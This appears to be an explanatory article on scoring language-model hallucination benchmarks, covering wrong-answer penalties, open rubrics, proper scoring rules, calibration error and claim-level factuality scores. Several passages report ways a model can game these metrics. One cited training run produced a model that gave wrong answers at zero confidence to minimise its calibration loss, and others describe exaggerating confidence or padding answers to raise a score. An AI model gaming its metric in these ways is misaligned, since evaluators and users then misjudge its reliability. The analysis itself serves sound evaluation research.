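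A model can only use the threshold well if it accurately estimates how likely its answers are to be right. Suppose a model has 80% confidence in a group of answers, but only 40% of them are right. At a penalty of 1, it will answer them all and lose a net 20 points per 100 questions. A low net score can therefore come from ignorance, overconfidence or both, and separate figures for accuracy and wrong answers are still needed to tell which.

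### The correction for guessing in school tests

Examiners used penalties long before language models existed. OpenAI lists several exams that subtract points for wrong answers or once did, including India's JEE and NEET entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT and GRE. The traditional correction for guessing on a multiple-choice test is

score = *R* − *W* / (*k* − 1)

where *R* is the number of right answers, *W* is the number of wrong ones and *k* is the number of options per question. This is a penalty of 1/(*k* − 1), which gives a threshold of 1/*k*, exactly the chance of picking the right option at random. With five options, a blind guess gains one point a fifth of the time and loses a quarter of a point otherwise, so its average value is zero.

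A test-taker with some knowledge should still guess. If a wrong answer loses a quarter of a point, someone who can rule out two of the five options gains an average of 1/3 − (2/3 × 1/4), or a sixth of a point, by guessing. Cautious people who leave the question blank give that up. The economist Katherine Baldiga tested this in an experiment published in 2014, using practice questions for the SAT's history tests. Everyone answered every question when there was no penalty for wrong answers. When there was a small penalty, women skipped more questions than men, although they knew the material equally well. People who skipped questions scored worse than others with the same knowledge, so the scores depended partly on willingness to take risks.

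This is a smaller problem for language models, because evaluators who add a penalty want to measure caution as well as knowledge. But a model can still lose points for the wrong level of caution if it doesn't know the penalty. The school formula also doesn't help much in choosing a penalty for open questions, which have no fixed list of options. If an evaluator treated a birthday as a question with 365 options, the penalty would be 1/364 of a point, far too small to discourage a model with even a faint hint from guessing.

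### Choosing the penalty

The table shows the net scores of Models A, B and C, multiplied by 100, at four penalties.

| | Correct | Wrong | Penalty 0 | Penalty 0.5 | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 45 | 50 | 27.5 | 5 | −85 |
| Model B | 42 | 18 | 42 | 33 | 24 | −12 |
| Model C | 25 | 3 | 25 | 23.5 | 22 | 16 |

Each model scores highest at some penalty. A has 8 more correct answers than B and 27 more wrong ones, so they tie when the penalty is 8/27, or about 0.30. B has 17 more correct answers than C and 15 more wrong ones, so they tie at 17/15, or about 1.13. These penalties correspond to confidence thresholds of 23% and 53%. An evaluator who thinks a model should answer when it is at least 50% sure will therefore rank B first, while one who prefers 55% will rank C first.

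Choosing the penalty means judging how much a wrong answer harms the person who receives it. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the load limit of a lift. They also cite OpenAI's published rules for its models, which rank a correct answer first, no answer second and a wrong answer last. That ranking requires a penalty above zero but allows one of any size, so it is not enough to determine the order of A, B and C.

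The size of the penalty can also change the order of leading models. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of AA-Omniscience questions correctly, compared with 65.4% for its predecessor, Fable 5. Of the questions each model did not answer correctly, Fable 5.1 gave a wrong answer to 72.6% and Fable 5 to 63.6%. Fable 5.1 therefore gave about 1.8 more correct answers per 100 questions and 1.8 more wrong ones, so the two models tied at a penalty of 1. Fable 5.1 would have led at any lower penalty and Fable 5 at any higher one.

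Other comparisons hardly depend on the penalty. In the SimpleQA results of Kalai and colleagues, GPT-5-mini scores higher than o4-mini at any penalty above about 0.08. Evaluators could make the choice less arbitrary by publishing scores at several penalties, so that readers can see whether a model's lead depends on the one chosen.

### How AA-Omniscience works

AA-Omniscience subtracts one point for each wrong answer. Its first version, from November 2025, had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and a combined domain of science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues chose domains in which people use language models for paid work and need precise facts. These domains account for 44% of US wages.

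GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then filtered and revised them. It made vague questions more specific. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so GPT-5 changed it to ask about a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It also removed questions that tested memory of a particular document, such as the date of the last change to the Python 3.13 documentation. Jackson and colleagues then tried the questions on models from many laboratories to make sure the final set was hard. They acknowledge that the wording may favour OpenAI's models because GPT-5 wrote it, although an Anthropic model took first place at launch.

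Models have no access to tools. The prompt names the topic, asks for the answer alone, and tells the model to say if it doesn't know or needs more context, since this is better than a wrong answer. It doesn't mention the penalty, unlike the open rubrics that Kalai and colleagues propose. A model might reasonably take the instruction to mean it should answer only when nearly certain. If it then abstained on questions where it was 70% sure, it would give up an average of 0.4 points on each, much like the cautious people in Baldiga's experiment.

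Only three of the 36 models in the original paper scored above zero, meaning they gave more correct answers than wrong ones. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with 4.8, followed by GPT-5.1 and Grok 4. Opus had an accuracy of 36%, three points below Grok 4 and GPT-5, but it gave fewer wrong answers than either. GPT-5's accuracy and hallucination rate imply a net score of about −10. The much smaller Claude 4.5 Haiku answered 16% of the questions correctly and 22% wrongly, so its net score of about −6 put it ahead of GPT-5, which had more than twice as many correct answers. With a penalty of 0.5 per wrong answer, GPT-5 would score about 14 and Haiku about 5.

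A penalty of 1 does not always favour cautious models. Soon after the launch, Gemini 3 Pro took the lead with a score of 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Its accuracy was about 53%, 14 points higher than Grok 4's, so it must have answered about 40% of the questions wrongly. Claude 4.1 Opus answered only 31% wrongly, but Gemini 3 Pro scored higher because its lead in correct answers was larger than the difference in wrong answers.

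### Scores on versions 1 and 1.1

Net scores rose quickly during 2026. The table gives some of the highest scores that Artificial Analysis has published.

| Date | Version | Model | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 1 | Claude 4.1 Opus | 4.8 |
| Soon after launch | 1 | Gemini 3 Pro | 13 |
| June 2026 | 1 | Claude Fable 5 | 40 |
| September 2026 | 1 | Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 | 43 |
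| December 2026 | 1.1 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 67 |

Most of this progress is surely real. Fable 5's score of 40 in June was seven points above the previous best (Artificial Analysis, 2026), and both models took the same version of the test. The rise from 40 to 43 is probably not progress, because both scores are Fable 5's. The 43 comes from the accuracy and hallucination rate that Artificial Analysis reported for the model in September. A likely cause of the rise is a change in grading. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) updated several evaluations, including AA-Omniscience, and said that more robust grading had raised scores slightly.

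Version 1.1 changed much more. According to Artificial Analysis, it has 3,000 questions on the same number of topics as before. The firm removed the questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published for version 1. It also added new questions and revised existing ones that were ambiguous or contained errors. GPT-5.6 Luna replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash as the grader.

Removing easy questions can lower a net score considerably. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 25 wrongly, for a net score of 35%. If the evaluator removes 20 questions that the model got right, 40 correct and 25 wrong answers remain out of 80, and the score falls to 19%. The model is no less reliable than before, but its wrong answers make up a larger share of the harder test.

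The 24-point gap between Fable 5.1's score in September and Fable 5.2's in December does not measure the improvement between the models, because the questions and grader also changed. Most models scored lower on version 1.1, so the true improvement may well be larger, but a fair comparison needs both models' results on the same version.

Fable 5.2 currently holds the top three places in the results from Artificial Analysis. It scores 67 at its maximum effort setting, 65 at the next setting down and 64 at the one below that, with accuracy of 79%, 78% and 77%. With more reasoning, from the lowest of these three settings to the highest, accuracy rose by about two points and the net score by about three, so the number of wrong answers also fell slightly.

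### A model that refuses every question

A model that abstains on every question has a net score of zero. In November 2025 this would have put it fourth of 37, behind Grok 4 and ahead of GPT-5, even though it would have been useless. Jackson and colleagues raise this objection and reply that no real model behaved this way. The model that abstained most often did so on 58% of the questions, and the next on 35%. They also suggest that a future version could lower the penalty to 0.5. A model that answered everything and was right half the time would then score 25 instead of 0, while one that always abstained would still score 0.

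The lower penalty of 0.5 would have moved many models above zero. Grok 4 and Claude 4.1 Opus would both have scored about 20. But it would also have lowered the confidence threshold to 33%, so that models gained points on average by giving answers that were more likely to be wrong than right, and it would have weakened the incentive that Kalai and colleagues want to create. In their SimpleQA experiment, the consistency check removed 10 of Gemini 3 Pro's correct answers per 100 questions and 19 of its wrong ones. With a penalty of 0.5, the points lost and gained would almost cancel out, and a developer would have little reason to adopt the check.

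Fourth place for a silent model can also be defended. A silent model scores zero, and a model that answers scores above zero when its ratio of correct to wrong answers is greater than the penalty. A penalty of 1 treats a wrong answer as being as harmful as a correct one is helpful, so a model that scores zero leaves its users no better off than if they had not asked. If that weighting is right, most of the models in the 2025 results would have done better to answer none of these questions. The result is weak evidence about easier questions, because Jackson and colleagues selected questions that are hard for leading models. Anyone who wants to know which model has the most knowledge can look at accuracy, where the silent model comes last.

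The objection matters much less now that scores are higher. A model that never answers is 67 points behind the leader, Fable 5.2, and beats only weaker models with negative scores. Fable 5.2 gives 79 correct answers for every 12 wrong ones, so its score would stay above zero at any penalty below about 6.6 points per wrong answer. For Claude 4.1 Opus in 2025, the limit was about 1.2 points.

Artificial Analysis therefore has little reason to lower the penalty and could now raise it. Fable 5.2's current answers would score about 43 at a penalty of 3 and about −29 at a penalty of 9. A penalty of 9 suits someone who wants an answer only if it is at least 90% likely to be right. At that penalty, the silent model would again score higher than Fable 5.2 unless Fable 5.2 abstained more often.

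## Stating the penalty in advance or scoring the model's confidence

The score of −29 for Claude Fable 5.2 at a penalty of 9 is partly unfair, because the model wasn't told that an error would lose it nine points and might have abstained more if it had been. Some researchers therefore want to tell the model the penalty before it answers. Others prefer to ask the model how likely its answer is to be right and score that probability, which amounts to testing the model at every penalty at once.

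### How an open rubric works

Kalai and colleagues call a question "open rubric" if the test-taker can see how errors and abstentions will be scored. The evaluator picks a confidence threshold *t*, tells the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and deducts a penalty matched to *t* for each error. At a threshold of zero, the evaluator tells the model to make its best guess, as Epoch AI now does.

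A well-behaved model answers fewer questions as the threshold rises, and never answers one that it declined at a lower threshold. Suppose a model's confidence estimates are accurate on a set of 100 questions. Its confidence is 95% on 40 of them, 80% on 20, 60% on another 20 and 20% on the last 20.

| Threshold | Penalty | Answered | Correct | Wrong | Net score | Net score if it answers everything |
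|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100 | 70 | 30 | 70 | 70 |
| 50% | 1 | 80 | 66 | 14 | 52 | 40 |
| 75% | 3 | 60 | 54 | 6 | 36 | −20 |
| 90% | 9 | 40 | 38 | 2 | 20 | −200 |

A model that follows the stated rule and isn't overconfident gains points on average from each question it answers, so its score stays above zero at every threshold. A clearly negative score under a stated penalty therefore means that the model was overconfident or ignored the rule, however little it knows. Under a hidden penalty, a negative score could also come from a model that reasonably assumed wrong answers would lose no points.

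Stating the penalty also lets an evaluator ask the same question at a low and a high penalty and see whether the model adapts. In *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture by Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo (2026) give the example of a wrong birthday, which is usually harmless but could cause harm in a hospital that uses birthdays to verify a patient's treatment.

Kalai and colleagues themselves make the main argument against open rubrics. People rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a chatbot something, so a test with no stated rule is closer to ordinary use. A model could learn to be careful only when someone mentions a penalty.

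### The experiment with four leading models

Kalai and colleagues tried open rubrics on all of SimpleQA, using the same four models and consistency check as in their test of accuracy. They began without stating any scoring rule. The wrong answers and abstentions below are calculated from their published scores and given as percentages of all questions.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct with check | Wrong with check | Abstained with check |
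|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 61 | 9 | 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 42 | 14 | 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 36 | 15 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 20 | 46 |

They then added a rule to each question, with thresholds of 0%, 50%, 75% and 90%. They worded the rule as credit for abstaining rather than a penalty for errors, so at the 75% threshold they told the model that an abstention would count as 75% correct. A small trial with penalties suggested similar results. With one exception, the models abstained more each time the threshold rose.

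The next table compares net scores, multiplied by 100, when the rule was hidden and when it was stated. None of the scores use the consistency check. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reproduces the stated-rule scores at penalties of 3 and 9. The hidden-rule scores at those penalties are approximate because they come from the rounded percentages above.

| Model | Penalty 1, hidden | Penalty 1, stated | Penalty 3, hidden | Penalty 3, stated | Penalty 9, hidden | Penalty 9, stated |
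|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43 | 46 | −13 | −5 | −180 | −150 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 18 | −83 | −31 | −350 | −134 |
| Grok 4 | 2 | 22 | −92 | −17 | −370 | −119 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 14 | −53 | −20 | −230 | −101 |

Stating the rule raised every score, and helped GPT-5 and Grok 4 much more than Gemini 3 Pro, so scores under a hidden penalty understate what these models can do. But all four models still scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, and would have scored higher by answering nothing. A score of −101 at a penalty of 9 requires at least 11 wrong answers per 100 questions, and Gemini 3 Pro's −150 requires at least 17. A model that answered only when it really was at least 90% likely to be right would give at most about 10 wrong answers per 100 questions, even if it answered them all.

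Stating the rule also made accuracy a better measure of knowledge. When Claude Opus 4.5 was told that abstentions would earn nothing, its accuracy rose from 37% to 46%. The ranking of GPT-5-mini and o4-mini reversed. With no rule, o4-mini had the higher accuracy, 20.6% against 16.0%, because GPT-5-mini declined 63% of the questions. When both were told to guess, GPT-5-mini answered 21.8% correctly and o4-mini 20.2%.

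With the rules stated, the consistency check raised scores at every non-zero penalty. At zero, Kalai and colleagues replaced the check with a different procedure, in which the model picks the better of its two answers and never abstains, and this also raised scores. They conclude that open rubrics consistently encourage developers to adopt the check. To get the gain at every penalty, however, developers would need a system that switches between the two procedures according to the stated rule, which seems reasonable to want but is more than the original check.

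The paper names GPT-5 as the OpenAI model it used, but the instructions for its code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper Evaluating large language models for accuracy*, list GPT-5.2. Anyone repeating the experiment should first find out which is correct. The whole run cost $2,779.

### Smaller models that ignore the threshold

In a follow-up, Moon tested whether smaller models adapt to a stated threshold. The test covered 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, taken from different stages of their training. Moon used the wording of Kalai and colleagues and added a line telling the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain". The table shows the average abstention rate on 500 short factual questions.

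| Prompt | No rule | Threshold 50% | Threshold 75% | Threshold 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule as Kalai and colleagues worded it | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The added line affected abstention much more than the threshold did, which had almost no effect. Without the line, the models abstained slightly less at higher thresholds, when they should have abstained more. An evaluator who tested only the 75% threshold with the added line would see 91% abstention and might conclude that the models were following the rule. A model that abstains often can also choose badly which questions to answer. On a sample of 200 questions from SimpleQA Verified, OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, declined 88% at the 75% threshold, and all 24 of its answers were wrong.

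The models may have been unable to estimate how likely they were to be right. To rule this out, Moon showed them one of their own answers, gave them the probability that it was correct and the threshold, and asked whether to give the answer. They averaged 0.04 on a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold. Two somewhat larger models did better, with Qwen3-14B scoring 0.46 and Phi-4 scoring 0.31. But when they had to judge their own answers, with the "I abstain" line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed their abstention rate by only about three percentage points.

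*Good Memory Has ECC* (2026) found similar problems when it gave models that process images and text two scoring rules, with thresholds of 25% and 80%. InternVL3.5 30B answered 100% of the questions under the first rule and 99.8% under the second. A version that reasons before answering went from 59% to 55%.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) used multiple-choice questions with four options and raised the threshold in steps of 10 points. The prompt written for GPT-4o hardly worked on Google's Gemma 3 27B, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The experimenters generated 20 paraphrases of the prompt and kept the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. GPT-4o, by contrast, abstained too often. According to Moon, it abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%, although a blind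 guess among four options is right 25% of the time.

These results are evidence against using open rubrics to make small models careful, but not against using them as a test, since they exposed many models' failure to follow the rule. The leading models in the *Nature* experiment did respond to the rule, but not enough. Sensitivity to wording is a more serious problem, because a benchmark has to use one wording for every model. At the 75% threshold, Moon's paraphrases of the same rule produced average abstention rates from 10% to 35%. An evaluator can reduce the problem by testing several thresholds and wordings, though this requires more runs.

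### Scoring a stated probability

The alternative is to let the model state its confidence and leave the decision about whether to trust the answer to someone else. If a model says it is 90% sure, the evaluator needs a score that depends on both the 90% and whether the answer was right. The two most common are the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950 for weather forecasts, and the logarithmic score. Write *p* for the stated probability and let *y* be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Then

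Brier score = (*p* − *y*)²

logarithmic score = −ln(*p*) if right, −ln(1 − *p*) if wrong

Lower is better for both.

| Stated confidence | Brier, right | Brier, wrong | Logarithmic, right | Logarithmic, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 | Infinite |

The Brier penalty for an answer given with 90% confidence is 0.01 if the answer is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most in how they treat near-certainty. Raising the confidence of a wrong answer from 90% to 99% adds only 0.17 to its Brier score but doubles its logarithmic score, and a single wrong answer at 100% makes a model's average logarithmic score infinite.

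Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that a model gets its best expected score by stating what it really believes. For the Brier score, suppose the model believes its answer has a probability *q* of being right but states *p*. Its expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The second term doesn't depend on the confidence the model states, and the first is smallest when *p* equals *q*. Overstating and understating confidence by the same amount therefore increase the expected loss equally. If a model's actual confidence is 70%, stating either 90% or 50% adds 0.04 to its expected loss.

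### Averaging over every threshold

The Brier score can also be derived from the penalties in an open rubric. Let a correct answer earn 1 − *t* points, a wrong one lose *t* points and an abstention earn zero. These are the net score's payoffs multiplied by 1 − *t*, so the threshold is still *t*. A model with confidence *p* that follows the rule answers whenever *t* is below *p* and abstains otherwise. Averaging its points over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives

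if right: ∫₀ᵖ (1 − *t*) d*t* = *p* − *p*²/2 = ½ − ½(1 − *p*)²

if wrong: −∫₀ᵖ *t* d*t* = −½*p*²

The squared terms are the Brier scores for a right and a wrong answer, so both lines fit one formula:

average points = ½(*y* − Brier score)

For an answer stated at 90%, this gives 0.495 if it is right and −0.405 if it is wrong. Moon notes that proper scoring rules in general are mixtures of such threshold scores. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the logarithmic score gives more weight to those near 0% and 100%. Choosing between them means deciding which penalties matter most, which is similar to picking a single penalty but less drastic.

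The *y* in the formula matters when comparing models, because two models usually give different answers. If two sets of confidence statements refer to the same answers, *y* adds the same constant to both, and the Brier score alone ranks them correctly. But suppose one model gets every question wrong and always states 0% confidence, while another gets 80% right and always states 80%. The first has a perfect Brier score of 0 and the second has 0.16, yet averaged over thresholds, the first earns 0 points and the second earns ½(0.80 − 0.16) = 0.32. An evaluator who wants to rank models should use the threshold average, or report accuracy beside the Brier score.

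### Calibration error and Humanity's Last Exam

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of its answers at 70% confidence are correct. To measure calibration error, an evaluator groups answers by stated confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy. Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence, of which 30 are right, and 40 answers at 50% confidence, of which 20 are right. The gaps are 40 points and 0 points, and their average, weighted by the number of answers, is 24. A common variant squares the gaps before averaging and then takes the square root of the average, which gives 31 here because squaring counts large gaps more heavily.

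Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions, uses the squared variant. The model gives a final answer and estimates its confidence in it. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) reports that when the test first appeared, models typically had calibration errors above 80 points with accuracy below 10%. By August 2025 the calibration errors ranged from 34 to 89. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* lists Scale AI's February 2026 figures as 46 for Claude Opus 4.6, 49 for GPT-5 Pro and 50 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Newer models now lead, but these strong models were still far too confident on this test.

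The improvement is hard to interpret because calibration error depends on how difficult the questions are. A model that always states 90% confidence has a calibration error of 80 percentage points when it gets 10% of the questions right and 15 when it gets 75% right, even though it is no better at judging its own answers in the second case. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study, similarly found that models were most overconfident on hard tests and substantially underconfident on easy ones. A model could therefore have a much larger calibration error in law than in medicine only because the law questions were harder.

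Calibration error is also a poor measure of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that answers every question wrongly has a calibration error of zero if it states 0% confidence each time. A model that answers every question correctly at 0% confidence would have the highest possible calibration error, even though it never hallucinates.

The first case has occurred in practice. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes training a model to minimise its logarithmic score. Accuracy fell from 9% to zero, and calibration error fell from 51 points to half a point. The model had learned to give wrong answers with zero confidence, which incur no penalty. When the reward also counted correct answers, accuracy was 21% and calibration error was 6 points.

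The Center for AI Safety includes miscalibration on Humanity's Last Exam among the six tests that it averages into a risk index, according to its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. A model could improve on that test by stating lower confidence while giving exactly the same false answers, which is a reason to be careful with indexes that use calibration error by itself. Whether the change makes the model safer depends on whether people notice the lower confidence.

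### The Distributional Correctness Score

Evaluators can also skip the stated number and read the model's probabilities directly. When a language model answers a multiple-choice question, it assigns a probability to each option. Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, proposes adding "I don't know" as an option and scoring the whole set of probabilities. In its default form, the Distributional Correctness Score is

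DCS = (*p*_correct − *p*_wrong) × (1 − *p*_IDK)

where *p*_wrong is the total probability on wrong options and *p*_IDK is the probability on "I don't know". The score runs from −1 for certainty in a wrong answer to 1 for certainty in the right one, and complete abstention scores 0. Two weights, left at 1 here, let an evaluator make errors more or less costly.

Burns illustrates the idea with two models that both put 40% probability on the correct option. One puts 59% on wrong options and 1% on "I don't know". The other puts 21% on wrong options and 39% on "I don't know".

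first model: (0.40 − 0.59) × 0.99 = −0.19

second model: (0.40 − 0.21) × 0.61 = 0.12

Accuracy is the same for both models if each gives the correct option the highest probability. The Brier score for the 40% is also the same. The Distributional Correctness Score gives the second model a better score because it expresses its uncertainty as "I don't know".

Burns adapted 12 existing benchmarks and tested six models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. On six of the benchmarks, every model's average score was negative. The highest score was 0.19, for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam on which its accuracy was 0.678. Much of the gap between the two figures comes from the change of scale. With 67.8% correct and at most 32.2% wrong, the model's net score at a penalty of 1 would be at least 0.36. The remaining difference, 0.17 or somewhat more, reflects how the model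 spread its probabilities.

On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the spread of probabilities affects the score far more. Mistral 7B had a net score of about zero and a Distributional Correctness Score of −0.34. It chose the right option about as often as a wrong one, but put most of its probability on wrong options overall.

Burns deliberately accepts that the score is not a proper scoring rule, a weakness that lets a model raise its expected score by exaggerating its confidence. Suppose a model's confidence is 60% in one option and 40% in another. If it reports those probabilities, it scores 0.2 when the first option is right and −0.2 when the second is, for an average of 0.04. If it reports 100% for the first option, its average is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. With the default weights, the best strategy is always to report 100% when confidence in an option is above 50% and to abstain completely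 when it is below. Burns replies that the aim is trustworthy behaviour rather than calibrated probabilities, since each question has one definite answer. But the score was meant to encourage models to express their uncertainty, and a model that reports 100% when its confidence is 60% is not doing so.

The score also requires the probability of every option. Anyone can calculate these probabilities for an open model, but some companies' interfaces don't provide them, and open-ended questions have no fixed options. Asking the model to state its confidence in words or numbers works with any chatbot, so Humanity's Last Exam could use this method for models from every company.

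### Stated confidence, behaviour and prose

A model's stated confidence is useful only if it is related to what the model knows and does. In Moon's experiment it was only weakly related to either. OLMo 3 stated at least 90% confidence on 93% of the questions, although none of the 12 model versions got more than 61% right when told to answer everything. When the rule gave a confidence threshold, the models were only 6 percentage points more likely to answer when their stated confidence was above the threshold than when it was below. If they had followed their stated confidence, the difference would have been 100 points.

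Moon got better results by choosing which answers to keep instead of leaving that decision to the model. Moon asked the model in a fresh conversation whether its earlier answer was correct, and read the probability it gave to "correct" instead of asking it to state a number. Moon then adjusted these probabilities using questions with known answers, and kept only the answers whose adjusted probability was above the threshold.

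| Threshold | Answers kept | Accuracy of kept answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46% | 71% |
| 75% | 17% | 82% |
| 90% | 4% | 89% |

The models therefore had usable information about their own reliability but did not act on it. However, the adjustment did not always work on other questions. When Moon fitted it on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, another set of factual questions, the system kept 29% of its answers at the 75% threshold and scored worse than a model that abstained on every question. A benchmark that covers several domains would need to check calibration in each one, because answers given with 80% confidence may be right about 80% of the time in history but only half the time in law.

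Chatbot users rarely see thresholds or probabilities, but they sometimes see phrases such as "I would guess". Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their grades of correct, wrong and abstained do not account for such phrases, and suggest adapting benchmarks to score them. They also warn that some users ignore statements of low confidence, in which case withholding a doubtful answer may be better than giving it with a confidence score.

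Even deciding whether a reply is an abstention can be difficult. For one of Moon's models, a language model grader counted 20% of the replies as abstentions, while a simple program that looked for an abstention phrase in the first sentence counted 1%. Scoring hedged answers by the probability they imply would be harder still, because the grader would have to decide whether "probably" means 60% or 90%, and a reader might decide differently.

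## Penalising false claims in long answers

The scores described so far treat each response as a single answer that is right, wrong or withheld. A legal memo can make a hundred claims, 97 of them true and 3 false, and a single label for the whole memo doesn't show how many are false. If a grader marks every response with a false claim as a hallucination, a memo with one wrong date gets the same label as a memo that is mostly invented.

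The share of responses that get this label also depends heavily on their length. According to Harvey's *BigLaw Bench* (2024), the company's AI assistant for law firms hallucinated in about 1 in 500 claims. If its errors were independent, about one in six of its 90-claim answers would contain at least one false claim. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* counts queries instead of claims, and reports that legal AI models hallucinated on at least 1 query in 6. The two groups tested different products on different questions, but the same product could have both error rates.

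The two main alternatives to a single label are to deduct points in proportion to the false claims, or to use a gate, which gives the whole answer no credit if it contains a serious falsehood. Harvey has used both. Its earlier benchmark added points for each requirement an answer met and subtracted them for errors such as hallucinations. GPT-5 scored 89% on it, according to Artificial Lawyer's *GPT-5 Tops Harvey’s BigLaw Bench Eval* (2025). Harvey's newer benchmark gives no partial credit, and the top score on the version with a gate is 21%.

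### Splitting an answer into claims

To deduct in proportion, an evaluator has to count the true claims as well as the false ones. Suppose a report on a company takeover says: "Pinnacle signed the licence in 2021. It becomes non-exclusive after a change of control, which would cost the company $12 million a year." The usual procedure has five steps:

1. A language model splits the text into short claims that each state one fact. Here they are the date, the loss of exclusivity and the cost.
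2. The model rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone. "It becomes non-exclusive" turns into "The Pinnacle licence becomes non-exclusive after a change of control".
3. Some methods then discard claims that have nothing to do with the question.
4. A checker, usually another language model, looks for evidence in a chosen source, such as Wikipedia, the web or the documents supplied with the task. It marks each claim as supported or unsupported.
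5. The evaluator turns the counts into a score.

If the contract confirms the date and the loss of exclusivity but no document mentions the cost, the documents support two of the three claims, or 67%. An evaluator who split the cost into two claims, "the company would lose money" and "the loss would be $12 million a year", would get 50%, because the documents would support two of four. Percentages from two evaluators are therefore comparable only if both split text in the same way.

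### Scores based on the share of true claims

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) made this procedure popular. Language models wrote biographies, and each biography's precision was the share of its claims that Wikipedia supported. A model's score was its average precision over the responses in which it didn't abstain. ChatGPT scored 58% when people checked the claims. Precision is attempted accuracy applied to claims instead of questions, so it has the same weakness. A model can score 100% by writing one safe sentence about each person.

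*Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), by Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind, tried to fix this by also rewarding length. Their checker, SAFE, looks up each claim with Google Search. Their score, F1@K, depends on a number *K*, the number of true claims that a reader is assumed to want. If an answer makes *n* claims and *S* of them are supported, then

precision = *S* / *n*

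recall = *S* / *K*, up to a maximum of 1

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table compares a short answer and a long one with *K* set to 20. The last column shows an alternative score, which adds one point for each true claim and subtracts three for each false one.

| | True claims | False claims | Precision | Recall | F1@20 | Points with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
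| Short answer | 9 | 1 | .90 | .45 | .60 | 6 |
| Long answer | 30 | 10 | .75 | 1.00 | .86 | 0 |

F1@20 scores the long answer much higher than the short one, although the long answer contains ten false claims and the short one contains only one. With a penalty of 3 per false claim, the short answer scores higher. The two answers tie at a penalty of 21/9, or about 2.3, because the long answer has 21 more true claims and 9 more false ones. Someone who wants background reading might accept the extra false claims to get the extra true ones, but a lawyer about to send the text to a client probably wouldn't.

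F1@K is lenient for the same reason as SimpleQA's F-score. When an answer has fewer than *K* true claims, the formula simplifies to 2*S* / (*K* + *n*), which is SimpleQA's formula with *K* in place of the number of questions. Adding a claim then raises the expected score if its chance of being true is more than half the current score. For the short answer, that threshold is 30%, so a model could gain by adding claims that are probably false. Once an answer has *K* true claims, recall can't rise, and a new claim helps only if it is more likely to be true than the average claim already there.

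*HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) reports three separate figures. The hallucination score is the average share of unsupported claims in a model's responses, and the response ratio is the share of prompts that the model answers. The utility score gives each response a score equal to its share of supported claims and gives an abstention zero. The benchmark covers nine domains, and even the best models had hallucination scores of up to 86% in some of them.

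The utility score never penalises a model for answering instead of abstaining, because an abstention scores the same as an answer in which every claim is false. Suppose one model answers 60 of 100 prompts and 10% of its claims are false, while another answers all 100 and 40% of its claims are false. The second model scores higher, at .60 to the first model's .54. *HALoGEN* avoids this problem on prompts that can't be answered truthfully, such as a request for references that support a false statement, by giving the model credit for declining.

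### Voiding the whole answer

The argument for a gate is that a reader who knows a memo contains one serious falsehood, but not where it is, has to recheck the whole memo. Even if the other 99 claims are true, they save the reader little work.

Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026), in *Open-Sourcing Harvey’s Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark*, make a related argument about omissions. They argue that a report which finds eight of ten risks in a deal is not 80% useful, because either missing risk could change the deal's terms or surface after it closes. In one of their tasks, a model gets a folder of documents about the fictional $458 million purchase of a software company. It must find every contract with terms that a change of ownership would trigger, and write a memo for the deal team and the board. The marking scheme has 57 pass-or-fail criteria covering nine legal issues that the task's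 writers planted in the documents. Under a rule called all-pass grading, the model completes the task only if it passes all 57.

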